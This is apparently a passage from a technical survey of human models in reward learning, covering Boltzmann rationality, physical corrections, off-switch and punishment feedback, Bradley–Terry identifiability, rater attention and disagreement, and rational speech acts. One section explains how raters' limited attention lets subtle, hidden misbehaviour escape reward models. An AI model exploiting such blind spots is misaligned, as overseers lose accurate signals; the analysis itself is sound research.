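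The person may also care about a feature that the robot does not represent. Bobu and colleagues describe a robot that represents only its distance from the table, while the person keeps pushing it to straighten a tilted mug. With β fixed in advance, the robot treats each push as evidence about the table, learns weights that correspond to nothing the person wants, and starts to oscillate. They instead estimate β from the push itself. If the push was an inefficient way to change any feature the robot represents, the robot lowers β and learns less from the push. In a study with 12 participants, this significantly reduced errors when the robot lacked the relevant feature and made no significant difference when the robot had it.

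However, this changes what β means. In Jeon and colleagues' formula a low β describes an unreliable person, while here it can also describe a reliable person whose preferences the robot cannot represent. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a missing feature from a wrong Boltzmann model. A high β does not guarantee that the robot has identified the right preference either. In one of their experiments, participants guided the arm to keep a cup away from their own bodies. Some of their paths also happened to avoid a laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that the participants were avoiding the laptop.

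Interpreting the timing of a correction also requires a model of the human. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) uses 876 corrections that 120 people made to a robot arm to compare two assumptions about when people step in. Either the robot's behaviour looks steadily worse to the person until they intervene, or it looks better up to a peak and then worse. In one comparison, a model based on steady decline predicted the moment of intervention with an average error of 0.94 seconds, against 1.11 seconds for the model based on a peak. This is useful evidence about when people intervene, but nobody can observe what the participants valued, so Wang and Fitzgerald scored the models on predicting interventions and inferring the goal of the task. They also note that people's decisions to intervene do not always match whether the robot is succeeding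 or failing.

People sometimes need to push a robot several times to make one correction. Jeon and colleagues combine feedback by multiplying the probabilities of each piece, which assumes that the pieces are independent of one another once the reward function is known. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) interprets the pushes together, because a series may carry more information than the same pushes taken separately.

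### The off switch

Jeon and colleagues model switching a robot off as a choice between pressing the off button and doing nothing. Pressing the button stands for the robot's path so far followed by standing still for the rest of the allotted time, while doing nothing stands for the path the robot was going to take. When someone switches the robot off, it therefore learns that standing still from then on was probably better than what it had planned.

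This requires the person to know the plan. Suppose a robot is heading for a flower bed but is about to turn, and its owner, who doesn't know about the turn, hits the button. The owner wanted to save the flowers, but the robot infers that they preferred stopping to its planned path, which was harmless. The grounding can also fail to match what the owner thinks the button does. If they press it to pause the robot during a phone call, they want the job finished later, but the robot will infer that they prefer it unfinished.

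Both options share the same past, so if rewards add up along a path, everything before the button press cancels out and only the future counts. *MAVRL* (2026), which trains a system on several kinds of simulated feedback, uses a different human model for the same button, in which the chance of a stop at each moment depends on accumulated regret. For example, a cleaning robot might spend an hour bumping into furniture and be about to do one last, good lap when its owner switches it off. Under Jeon and colleagues' model, the stop implies that the owner didn't want the last lap, whereas under the regret model it's a response to the hour of bumping.

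Pressing the button also gives the robot different information if the person could have pushed the arm instead. In an appendix, Jeon and colleagues simulate a robot crossing a grid with lava in it, where the person can either correct the path or switch the robot off. When every correction leads through lava, a sensible person uses the switch, and a robot that considers the corrections the person rejected becomes more confident that lava is bad. To model this, they add another rationality parameter for how well the person chooses between kinds of feedback. When the simulated person chose at random but the robot assumed a careful choice, the robot's inferences went badly wrong. They recommend dropping the assumption of a careful choice for people who are poor at choosing between kinds of feedback.

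Even when all the assumptions hold, a robot learns little about the reward function from a stop. Larian and colleagues compared stops with demonstrations, comparisons and corrections, and found that stops ruled out the fewest reward functions, whether the robot received five pieces of feedback or an unlimited number.

### Reward and punishment

Suppose a robot takes a path that its trainer values at 6, and the trainer, who expected a path worth 8, punishes it. If the robot takes the punishment literally, as a score of −1 for the path, it might prefer to stand still and receive 0, although the path was fairly good.

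Jeon and colleagues use a relative reading, in which the person chooses between reward, which stands for the path the robot took, and punishment, which stands for the path the person expected. If the robot's path is worth 6, the expected path is worth 8 and β is 1, the chance of punishment is e⁸/(e⁶ + e⁸), or about 88 per cent. From a punishment, the robot infers only that its path was probably worse than the expected one. Suppose another robot takes a path worth 3 when the person expected one worth 1, and earns praise. On the literal reading, the path worth 3 is better than the path worth 6. On the relative reading, both responses are consistent with the true values, but they give no information about how the two paths compare.

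*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) provides the evidence for a relative reading. In its experiment, people online trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain squares. Each person saw the dog behave badly, passably or well for two rounds, then passably in the third. They rated each step on a slider from −50 to 50, with negative ratings representing scolding and a mild electric shock, and positive ratings representing praise and treats. The average rating for the same first step of the third round was 9.8 if the dog had been bad, −18.3 if passable and −10.8 if good.

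So feedback depends on what the dog did before, and a literal reading is wrong for these trainers. But a simple version of the relative reading doesn't fit the results very well either. If people had expected the passable dog to go on as before, reward and punishment should have been about equally likely, but they gave it clearly negative ratings. Perhaps they expected it to improve, or compared it with the ideal route they were trying to teach. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, and the robot needs the right one to interpret the feedback, because it usually cannot observe the path people expected.

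A wrong guess about the expected path can lead a robot to reject a better one. Suppose the trainer punishes any path worth less than 7, whatever the robot usually does. A robot whose usual path is worth 2 tries one worth 6, and the trainer punishes it. If the robot assumes the trainer expected the usual path, it concludes that the new path is worse and goes back to the old one.

Two well-known algorithms make different assumptions about feedback. According to *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021), TAMER assumes that feedback depends only on the quality of the action, while COACH, introduced by MacGlashan and colleagues, assumes that it measures how much better the action is than the agent's current behaviour. Under COACH's assumption, a trainer should praise a good action less as the agent learns to take it reliably. A system built for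 constant praise can treat this decline as disapproval and unlearn the action. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found that COACH can behave sub-optimally under three models of feedback, including the one it was designed for, and proved that a modified version converges under all three. Knowing which model is right therefore matters less, though a trainer may not follow any of them.

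### Hand-written reward functions

A designer who writes a reward function for a robot is also giving feedback. Jeon and colleagues call this function a proxy reward and, following earlier work, treat it as evidence of what the designer wants. The choice set contains all the reward functions the designer might have written, and each stands for the behaviour it produces in the environments where the designer trained the robot. The robot therefore relies on the written function only as far as it produced good behaviour there.

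In one case study, a robot arm has to balance efficient movement against its distances from a person and a table. The designer's weights gave good paths in two training environments. Many other weights would have given the same paths there, but some of those weights led the arm too close to the person in two new environments. After one improved path and one comparison, all the remaining weights produced the right path in all four environments.

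Suppose a designer trains a delivery robot in a building without stairs and writes a reward function with no penalty for them. On a literal reading, stairs are harmless. On the proxy reading, the robot has learned nothing about stairs, because any penalty would have produced the same behaviour in training. The proxy reading is safer, but it can be wrong. If the designer knew the robot could climb stairs and left the penalty out on purpose, the robot will hesitate at every staircase for no reason. If the designer never checked the training runs, the robot will make the opposite mistake and treat faulty behaviour as approved.

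### What remains to be assumed

Flipping the signs of both r and β does not change the formula's predictions, so the formula still allows Armstrong and Mindermann's negated pair unless designers require β to be positive. The formula therefore does not solve the problem of inferring what people want, but it moves the assumptions about the person into the choice set, the grounding and β, where others can inspect and dispute them. The list of candidate reward functions is another assumption, as Bobu and colleagues' tilted mug example shows.

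Jeon and colleagues expect the formula to suit many kinds of feedback but not all, and they warn that a robot with a misspecified human model may infer a worse reward function than a designer could have written by hand. Lindner and El-Assady are more critical in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* (2022). They argue that feedback depends on who gives it and in what setting, and that it changes as people learn about the system, so researchers need human models that vary in the same ways. They also concede that researchers keep the simple models because these make learning tractable.

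Researchers were still using the framework in 2026, when Larian and colleagues adopted it outright to study which kind of feedback teaches a robot most. Demonstrations narrowed the possible reward functions most with five pieces of feedback of each kind, but comparisons narrowed them most when feedback was unlimited. These rankings depend on the choice sets. Each correction ruled out relatively little because Larian and colleagues gave it only one alternative. With Jeon and colleagues' choice set, each correction would have added a constraint for every push the person did not make.

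Other recent work keeps the exponential and adjusts β. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) cites Jeon and colleagues for the standard model, but lets β vary with how reliable each judgement is likely to be. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) gives every feature of a robot's path its own β for each question, and sets it to zero where the robot assumes the person was not paying attention. Someone who doesn't care whether a mug tilts and someone who didn't notice the tilt would give the same answer. The robot decides between these explanations when it sets β, before the person answers.

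## Pairwise comparisons and rankings: what the data can identify

The Bradley–Terry model, the usual model of how people answer comparisons, is Jeon and colleagues' formula with two options in the choice set. Ernst Zermelo published it in 1928 to rate chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952 (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023). Hamilton and colleagues' paper, *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, collects more than twenty ways of deriving it. The model restricts how answers to different comparisons can fit together, so some of its assumptions can be tested.

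### Reward plus noise

Suppose someone comparing answers A and B forms an impression of each, equal to its reward plus a random error, and picks the one that makes the better impression. She picks A unless the errors favour B by more than the difference in reward. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a slightly lopsided bell curve, then the difference between two errors follows a logistic distribution, and

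P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)) / s))

where s is the spread of the errors. The log-odds of choosing A are (r(A) − r(B)) / s, so 1/s does the work of the rationality parameter β. Researchers are free to choose s, since it only sets the unit of reward. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, set it to 1 for simplicity. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) lists a spread of 1 among three assumptions that reduce a more general model to Bradley–Terry. The other two are that the difference between two noisy scores is logistic and that its average equals the difference in reward.

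The Bradley-Terry formula can describe either consistent raters who disagree with each other or a single rater who sometimes makes mistakes. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) derives it from consistent raters. Each rater has a fixed bias for or against each answer, and the results look random only because developers pick raters at random. If A wins 75 per cent of comparisons, perhaps everyone prefers A but chooses B by mistake a quarter of the time, or perhaps a quarter of raters consistently prefer B. Giving everyone A would disappoint nobody in the first case but a quarter of raters in the second.

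On either reading, the model assumes the following:

- Each option has one reward, a single number. The customer who weighs alertness against her stomach differently from day to day does not fit.
- The errors have the same shape and size for every pair, so comparing two proofs is no more error-prone than comparing two greetings.
- Nothing but reward favours one option. The rater has no habit of picking the answer on the left or the longer one.
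- Other options make no difference to the odds between A and B.

Together, these assumptions imply that odds multiply. If A beats B three times out of four, the odds are 3 to 1. If B beats C equally often, A must beat C with odds of 9 to 1, or 90 per cent of the time. Given enough data, a different result would show that at least one assumption is false.

The exact shape of the noise is much harder to test. With normally distributed errors, which the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927, A would beat C 91 per cent of the time. Hamilton and colleagues report that the two models usually give very similar results in practice. Pairwise choices also do not determine the distribution of the errors in single impressions. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, proved that distributions other than the Gumbel also produce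 logistic differences, but that choices among three options rule the others out. He also showed that, among models with independent errors that all have the same distribution, only the Gumbel model guarantees an intuitive condition. If someone is choosing between a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk, the chance that they pick coffee should not change when the table holds ten identical servings of each drink instead of one.

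### Rankings

The standard extension to rankings is the Plackett–Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices. The person picks the best option, then the best of those left, and so on. For three options,

P(A, then B, then C) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)) + exp(r(C))) × exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(B)) + exp(r(C)))

*Modelling rankings in R* (2018) explains that the model assumes the psychologist Duncan Luce's axiom that the odds of choosing one item over another do not depend on which other items are available.

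People can also rank from the bottom up, by rejecting the worst option first, and under this model that changes the probabilities of the rankings. Suppose the café's customer, who picks coffee over tea 80 per cent of the time, values milk as much as tea. If she ranks the three drinks best-first, coffee comes top with probability 4/(4 + 1 + 1), or 67 per cent. If she ranks them worst-first by the same kind of rule, coffee survives the first rejection 89 per cent of the time and the second 80 per cent of the time, so it comes top 71 per cent of the time. Under both rules, she picks coffee over tea in 80 per cent of straight comparisons.

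Yellott (1980), in *Generalized Thurstone Models for Ranking*, credits Luce (1959) and Block and Marschak (1960) with showing that if best-first and worst-first rankings are both series of independent choices, and each ordering is equally likely either way, then the person must be indifferent between all the options. In the proof, each option has a weight, the exponential of its reward. For the two procedures to agree on pairs, the worst-first weights must be the reciprocals of the best-first weights. The procedures then agree on every ordering of three options only if each weight squared equals the product of the other two, which means that all three are equal. Yellott attributes the discrepancy to the asymmetry of the Gumbel distribution. Symmetric errors, such as Thurstone's, give the same probabilities in both directions.

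With three options, a computer search found that the probability of any one ordering never differs by more than 0.05 between the two rules, which Yellott considered practically impossible to detect. The difference can grow in longer lists. If the customer ranks coffee and nine other drinks that she likes exactly as much as tea, coffee comes top 31 per cent of the time under the best-first rule and 51 per cent under the worst-first rule. A system that assumes the wrong rule will therefore misjudge how much she likes coffee.

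Yellott proved that if choices from a set of options and its subsets cannot distinguish two noise models of this general type, rankings of those options cannot either. This holds even though ten options have over three million possible orderings and only ten possible first choices.

*Choosing to Rank* (2018) notes that the independence axiom often fails in practice. The paper uses 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi to compare Plackett–Luce with a model in which an item's appeal depends on what else is available. The second model typically assigned held-out rankings about twice the probability that Plackett–Luce did. Pooling people with different tastes can also violate the axiom, so this result doesn't necessarily mean that the other items changed any individual's preferences.

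### What a fitted model recovers

If the Bradley–Terry model is true, enough comparisons determine the differences between rewards, measured in units of the noise. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, note that adding a constant to every score leaves the predictions unchanged. Since raters usually compare answers to the same prompt, the constant can differ between prompts. If a poem scores 3 and a recipe written for a different prompt scores 1, it therefore doesn't follow that anyone values the poem more.

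Reward models rarely have enough comparisons to score each answer separately. Sun and colleagues contrast them with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two chatbots, which had collected more than 1.7 million comparisons of 130 chatbots. In a typical dataset for a reward model, each answer appears in only one comparison, so the model has to estimate the answer's score from features it shares with other answers. This adds the assumption that answers with similar features have similar rewards. Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network can recover the true scores in this setting, up to a constant, if the rewards vary smoothly enough with the features and the Bradley–Terry model holds.

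Data can fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly even if rewards did not produce them. Pukdee and colleagues show that the model fits exactly whenever the winning and losing answers to each prompt are drawn independently from two separate distributions. An answer's score is then the logarithm of how much more common it is among winners than among losers. A developer can create such data without anyone comparing answers, by taking every winner from a strong chatbot and every loser from a weak one. The "reward" then measures only how much likelier the strong chatbot was than the weak one to write the answer. Pukdee and colleagues also warn that the model may be misspecified when developers make each winner by editing the loser, because the two answers are then no longer independent.

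Fitting a Bradley–Terry model produces scores even when the model is false. Pukdee and colleagues prove that these are the scores of the Bradley–Terry model closest to the observed preferences. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as the model's predictions get worse. The fit minimises the average divergence between the observed and predicted chances of preferring one answer in a pair, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data.

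They checked this with simulated comparisons of 16 items. One set of preferences followed a Bradley–Terry model. They altered the other so that no scores could reproduce it, but kept its closest Bradley–Terry model the same. With 131,072 comparisons, training produced nearly the same scores in both cases. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell to 2.8 percentage points for the first set, but only to 6.6 for the second. For the second set, more data brought the fit closer to the best Bradley–Terry model, but even that model did not match the preferences well.

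The weights depend on which pairs the developers chose, so the scores do too. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that if no Bradley–Terry model can represent the preferences, the best-fitting rewards change with the distribution of answers that people compare. In that case, two developers could question the same people, receive unlimited and perfectly consistent data, and still attribute different preferences to them.

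### When attention varies from pair to pair

Raters have limited time, and some things are easier to check than others. They can see at once that an answer is long, fluent and confident, but may need ten minutes to find a false step in its reasoning. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, represents this as

log-odds of choosing A over B = default + attention × (reward of A − reward of B)

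The default is any pull towards one option that does not scale with reward, such as a habit of choosing the first answer. Attention is zero or positive and can differ between pairs, so in effect each pair has its own β. Xing says that the economic theory of rational inattention motivates the equation but does not fully imply it. In that theory, people acquire information only when it is worth the cost, and attention is one divided by that cost.

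Xing uses "reward" to mean the verdict developers want the rater to reach after considering all the relevant information. This is a normative assumption. If a rater prefers a confident answer after long thought, somebody still has to decide whether confidence is part of what makes the answer good or a default the developers should discount.

Cycles of comparisons, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, provide a test of the Bradley–Terry model. If the log-odds of each comparison are the difference between two rewards, the log-odds around the cycle sum to zero, because each reward is added once and subtracted once. Xing's Proposition 1 states that scores fitting the log-odds exactly exist if and only if this sum is zero for every cycle. The sums remain zero when attention is equal across pairs, since that only rescales the rewards, but they are generally not all zero when attention differs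 between pairs.

Comparisons can pass the cycle test even when raters are consistently biased. Suppose raters give concise answers a fixed bonus, whatever their quality. Because the bonus depends only on the answer, it cancels around every cycle just as reward does, and a Bradley–Terry model will fit perfectly with the bonus included in the scores.

Xing's main example shows how uneven attention can reverse a ranking. A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and there are no defaults. For some small number k, attention is k when people compare A with B, 5k for B with C, and k/2 for A with C. Multiplying by the reward differences gives log-odds of k, 5k and k in favour of the better item. With k at 0.1, the numbers are:

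| Pair | Reward difference | Attention | Log-odds for the better item | Share choosing it | Log-odds in the fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 52.5% | −0.067 |
| A and C | 2 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.267 |
| B and C | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 62.2% | 0.333 |

Every majority is right. The log-odds around the cycle add up to k + 5k − k = 5k, however, so no scores fit them exactly. For small log-odds, the closest Bradley–Terry model is almost the same as the one with the smallest squared errors. If the developers collect equal numbers of comparisons for each pair and C has a score of 0, the scores a and b for A and B are those that minimise

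(a − b − k)² + (a − k)² + (b − 5k)²

Setting the two derivatives to zero gives 2a − b = 2k and 2b − a = 4k, so a = 8k/3 and b = 10k/3, as in Xing's Example 1. The fitted model therefore ranks B above A. Xing adds that the order is still wrong at k = 0.4, where the majorities are about 60, 60 and 88 per cent.

A Bradley–Terry model ranks B above A because, as Hamilton and colleagues explain, it uses only each item's total number of wins once we know how often each pair was compared. If each pair is compared a hundred times, A wins about 105 times in all and B about 110. B wins more often because people easily notice that it is better than C, while A's larger advantage over C is hard to see.

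The result also depends on how often each pair is compared, as Pukdee and colleagues' theorem implies. If the developers compare A with B three times as often as each of the other pairs, and people's preferences and answers stay the same, the same calculation puts A above B by 2k/7. The order changes when the A–B pair is twice as common as each of the others.

A more flexible model would not make the rewards identifiable. In the first part of Xing's Proposition 3, defaults can take any value. Any rewards and any amounts of attention then fit the data, because each pair's default can account for whatever is left of the observed log-odds, just as a strong enough habit explained why a customer who wanted tea kept saying "coffee". This holds for any number of pairs, so asking about more items does not help.

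In the second part, all defaults are zero. Any rewards that agree with the direction of every majority then fit, because attention can account for the size of each majority. For the three items above, rewards of 2, 1 and 0 fit, as do 200, 1 and 0. The data establish that A is best and C is worst, which the Bradley–Terry fit gets wrong, but they don't establish how far apart the rewards are.

### Close pairs and hidden differences

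When raters split evenly between two options, the Bradley–Terry model implies that the options are equally good, but under Xing's equation the split may also mean that nobody noticed the difference. Suppose two answers about a medicine are identical except that one gives a dangerous dose. Raters who don't check the dose will choose each answer about half the time, and the reward model will learn to give the dose little weight. Xing distinguishes pairs like this, which are hard to judge because the difference is hidden, from pairs that are hard because the options are close in quality. Xing considers the hidden kind more dangerous for AI training because subtle misbehaviour is likely to be hidden.

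Collecting more answers is an expensive remedy. Suppose we know how much attention people pay, and want to learn only which of two options is better. If we accept an error probability of α, Xing proves that the number of answers required is at least

4 × (1 − 2α)² / (attention × reward difference)²

For an error probability of 5 per cent and a reward difference of 1, the required number of answers is 324 when attention is 0.1 and 32,400 when it is 0.01. At zero attention, no number of answers is enough. A reward difference of 0.1 with attention of 1 also requires 324 answers, and these cannot be distinguished from the answers for a difference of 1 with attention of 0.1.

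In the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, a comparison is most informative about the rewards when its result is least predictable, so a common rule of thumb is to spend raters' time on pairs that split evenly. This rule fails when a pair splits evenly because nobody is examining the relevant difference. Further answers from the same raters are then no more informative than coin tosses, and it would be more useful to help the raters see the difference. Xing suggests using response times to tell the two kinds of evenly split pair apart.

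Xing also finds more inconsistency around cycles in Chatbot Arena votes than chance would produce, but acknowledges that uneven attention is only one possible cause. Another is that the votes come from many people, who may want different things.

### Groups of raters who disagree

Suppose three raters are each perfectly consistent. One ranks the answers A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the group has no consistent ranking even though each rater does. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century. Dong and colleagues use the same pattern of two-thirds majorities to show the difficulty it poses for reward models. Each majority has log-odds of ln 2, so the total around the cycle is 3 × ln 2, or about 2.08. If the log-odds were differences between the answers' scores, the total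 would be zero.

A better network can make these conflicts more visible. If its internal features don't distinguish A from C, it has to give them the same score, which hides the cycle. Dong and colleagues prove that richer features reduce the error from lumping different answers together but tend to increase the error from disagreements that no single score can represent. The most accurate level of detail therefore depends on the dataset and is not always the highest.

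A developer may not need to represent everyone, and may only want to know which answer has the highest reward on average. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that no method can learn this from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data. The result does not depend on the Bradley–Terry model, and holds whenever there are at least two options and two types of rater whose chance of choosing an option changes continuously with its reward.

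In the first of two imaginary groups, everyone is alike and chooses A over B 56.3 per cent of the time, which under the Bradley–Terry model means a reward difference of 0.25 in A's favour. In the second, 70 per cent of people choose A with odds of 4 to 1, a difference of 1.39, while 30 per cent choose B with odds of 99 to 1, a difference of 4.60 the other way. Overall, the second group also chooses A 56.3 per cent of the time, but its average reward difference is 0.7 × 1.39 − 0.3 × 4.60, or about −0.41, so B has the higher average reward. If each answer comes from a new, unidentified person, the data cannot distinguish the two groups.

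The fitted scores follow a different quantity, the Borda count, which is the chance that a random rater prefers an answer to a randomly drawn alternative. Shirali and colleagues prove this for direct preference optimisation, a method that trains the chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model, and say that similar conclusions hold for RLHF. In their example, raters compare summaries of a text. One type of rater values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. A second type values the short summary at 4, the medium one at 1 and the long one at 0. A third values the medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries each average 1.33 and medium ones average 1, but medium summaries have the highest Borda count, because raters prefer them to either alternative 50.3 per cent of the time.

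Whether the medium summary is the wrong choice here is debatable. Two of the three types prefer it to a long one, and two prefer it to a short one. The average favours the extremes because it counts how strongly people feel, but estimates of that strength are comparable between people only if everyone's choices are equally noisy. A careful rater with a mild preference and a careless one with a strong preference can give the same answers. Shirali and colleagues argue for the average on mathematical grounds, but also say that how to combine people's rewards is a social and policy question.

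A less debatable problem is that the Borda count depends on which alternatives the developers include. In another of their examples, two types of rater disagree about which of two answers is best, and raising a third answer's share of the data from 2 to 4 per cent reverses the order of the first two. They also estimated rewards from the answers to 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys, and calculated the rankings that comparisons based on those rewards would produce. For 306 of the questions, some change in how often each alternative appeared altered the ranking.

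Knowing each rater's type helps to identify which answer has the higher average reward. Suppose one person of each type answers every question. The odds that they all choose A rather than all choose B are the product of their individual odds, so the log-odds are the sum of their reward differences. This sum has the same sign as the average, and Shirali and colleagues use it to train a chatbot towards the highest average reward. Their method discards every comparison on which the types disagree. They prove that, with more than three types, any method that trains the chatbot directly and is sure to reach the right answer must also discard these comparisons. The alternative is to train a reward model for each type and average the results. According to a result reported in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), comparisons cannot reveal the types when nobody has recorded them,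 and rankings of three or more answers are necessary.

### Recovering the order without the strength

Sun and colleagues defend reward models by arguing that the models do not need to measure strength of preference accurately. To pick the best of several answers, a developer needs only scores that put them in the same order as the true reward. The Bradley–Terry model is one way to get such scores, and Sun and colleagues propose an ordinary classifier as another.

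This defence works well when the chance of choosing an option rises with its reward advantage by the same rule for every rater and every pair, even if that rule is not logistic. If A has a higher reward than B, A does better than B against every opponent, so A has the higher Borda count. When developers draw the answers for comparison at random, the fitted scores follow the order of the Borda counts, and therefore the order of the rewards. Shirali and colleagues confirm that the two orders agree when raters are alike. The noise models in Yellott's basic class, with independent errors of one continuous shape, all follow such a rule, so a wrong guess about the shape of the noise does not change the order.

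If attention varies between pairs, Borda counts can mislead, as they do for Xing's three items. But the majority on each pair still picks the better item, as long as attention is above zero and there are no defaults, so a developer who counted majorities would rank A, B and C correctly. That requires many answers to the same question, and most datasets for reward models contain only one per question. Counting majorities also fails for Condorcet's three raters, because the majorities form a cycle.

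Defaults are harder to deal with. If raters favour longer answers by a fixed amount, the majority will prefer a longer but worse answer whenever that amount exceeds attention times the reward difference. No assumption about the shape of the noise corrects this. The developer has to assume that the default is zero or small, or measure it, as the café could by reordering its menu. Reordering would not isolate the effect of length, because a longer answer also differs in content, and raters might value the extra material.

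A correct ranking is enough for a developer who generates ten answers and keeps the best, but not for RLHF, which balances reward against a penalty for moving away from the original chatbot. In theory, the trained chatbot gives each answer with probability proportional to its original probability times exp(reward / penalty weight). Suppose the original chatbot gives two answers equally often and the penalty weight is 1. The trained chatbot will give the better answer 73 per cent of the time if the reward model scores it higher by 1, and 95 per cent of the time if the reward model scores it higher by 3, although the order is the same in both cases.

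## Verbal statements: what must be assumed about a speaker

Someone comparing two answers can only indicate which one they prefer. In a sentence they can say what they want and why, and mention things that are nowhere on the screen. Even so, a listener who takes "I want coffee" as evidence that the speaker wants coffee makes four assumptions:

- The words mean what the listener thinks they mean.
- The speaker knows what they want.
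- The speaker is sincere.
- The speaker chose these words over others they could have used. "I want coffee" is weaker evidence from someone who thinks the café sells nothing else.

Any of these can fail while the others hold. Someone who says "I want a quick Italian dinner" may be sincere, but a helper doesn't know which dish to start on. The robot in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) narrows this down by watching what the person puts in the pot. It asks a question, such as whether they want red or white sauce, only when the answer is likely to be worth the interruption. A speaker may also have no settled preference to report. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values. People can even misreport choices they have just made.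 As for sincerity, Goodman and Frank (2016), in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, point out that people also talk to flirt, insult or comfort.

### The rational speech acts model

The philosopher Paul Grice regarded talking as a kind of rational action, in which speakers choose their words to help listeners understand them. The rational speech acts model turns this idea into probabilities. Goodman and Stuhlmüller (2013), in *Knowledge and Implicature*, build it in three steps. A literal listener believes that the sentence is true and infers nothing more. A speaker chooses among several possible sentences, favouring those that would make a literal listener more confident of the truth. A pragmatic listener knows how the speaker chooses and reasons backwards from the sentence to what the speaker must have had in mind. If s is the true state of the world, u is what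 the speaker says and ∝ means "is proportional to", then

P_speaker(u | s) ∝ exp(α × ln P_literal(s | u))

P_listener(s | u) ∝ P_speaker(u | s) × P(s)

The number α measures how reliably the speaker picks the more informative sentence, and plays the same role as β.

Suppose there are three apples, every number of red ones is equally likely, and α is 1. Someone who can see all three says that some of them are red. This is literally true if one, two or three are red, so a literal listener gives each number a chance of one in three. But a speaker who saw three red apples could have said "all", which would have left a literal listener certain. She would therefore say "some" only a quarter of the time, but she would always say it if she saw one or two red apples. The pragmatic listener lowers the chance of three red apples to 0.25/(1 + 1 + 0.25), or one in nine.

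This inference depends on what the speaker knows. In one of Goodman and Stuhlmüller's experiments, 50 participants read about people like Laura, whose company receives letters that almost always contain cheques. Laura has looked at one, two or all three of the day's letters and says that some of the letters have cheques inside. Participants divided $100 in bets between the possible numbers of cheques. When Laura had looked at all three letters, they bet less on three cheques than on two. When she had looked at only one or two, this difference disappeared, at least among participants who believed she didn't know the full number. The same should apply to statements about preferences. If someone has tried two dishes out of three and says "I like some of these", it doesn't follow that they dislike the third.

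The inference also depends on which other sentences occurred to the speaker. Goodman and Frank describe an experiment in which most five-year-olds accepted the sentence "some of the horses jumped over the fence" when all three had. One explanation is that young children can reason about speakers quite well but do not think of "all" as something the speaker might have said instead.

A sophisticated speaker expects a pragmatic listener, and a more sophisticated listener expects such a speaker, so the reasoning could go on forever. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz explains in *Exploring the Rational Speech Act framework* that modellers stop it by assuming that someone in the chain does not reason strategically. Goodman and Frank say that the Rational Speech Act model describes what listeners assume about speakers, perhaps optimistically, and that how rational speakers are is a separate question.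 For example, speakers often say "glasses and no hat" when "glasses" would have been enough for a listener who reasoned as the model predicts.

### Informing a listener and getting a result

Jeon and colleagues treat instructions, like other feedback, as a choice. The choice set contains every instruction the person might have given, and each one stands for a uniform choice among the behaviours it allows. They describe this as equivalent to the rational speech acts model, and the two do share a structure, in which a speaker picks noisily from a list and a listener reasons backwards with Bayes' rule. But the standard speaker in the rational speech acts model wants the listener to believe the truth, while Jeon and colleagues' speaker wants the robot to do something good. The two models are equivalent only if "reward" can include the value of informing someone.

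*How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) treats this as a change to the model. A speaker who cares only about results will exaggerate when it helps. If spotted mushrooms are worth 1 point, telling a forager they are worth 2 may lead to better choices than the truth would. In the paper's experiment, participants regularly chose the true statement even when an exaggeration would have earned more.

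### A robot and some water

Jeon and colleagues use the instruction "Do not go into the water" to show why it matters what else the speaker could have said. A robot that never moves would obey it, but someone who wanted the robot to do nothing would probably have said so. A small calculation shows how much this inference depends on what we assume about the speaker.

Suppose a robot on an errand comes to some water, and can stay still, go round or go through. The robot considers two hypotheses about its owner. Under hypothesis 1, she wants it to finish the errand without getting wet, so staying still is worth 0, going round 1 and going through −1. Under hypothesis 2, she wants it to stay where it is, so staying still is worth 1 and the others 0. She can say "do nothing", say "do not go into the water", or say nothing. If β is 2, Jeon and colleagues' formula gives the following probabilities:

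| What she says | What the robot may do | Average reward, hypothesis 1 | Average reward, hypothesis 2 | Chance she says it, hypothesis 1 | Chance she says it, hypothesis 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Do nothing" | Stay still | 0 | 1 | 21% | 61% |
| "Do not go into the water" | Stay still or go round | 0.5 | 0.5 | 58% | 23% |
| Nothing | Anything | 0 | 0.33 | 21% | 16% |

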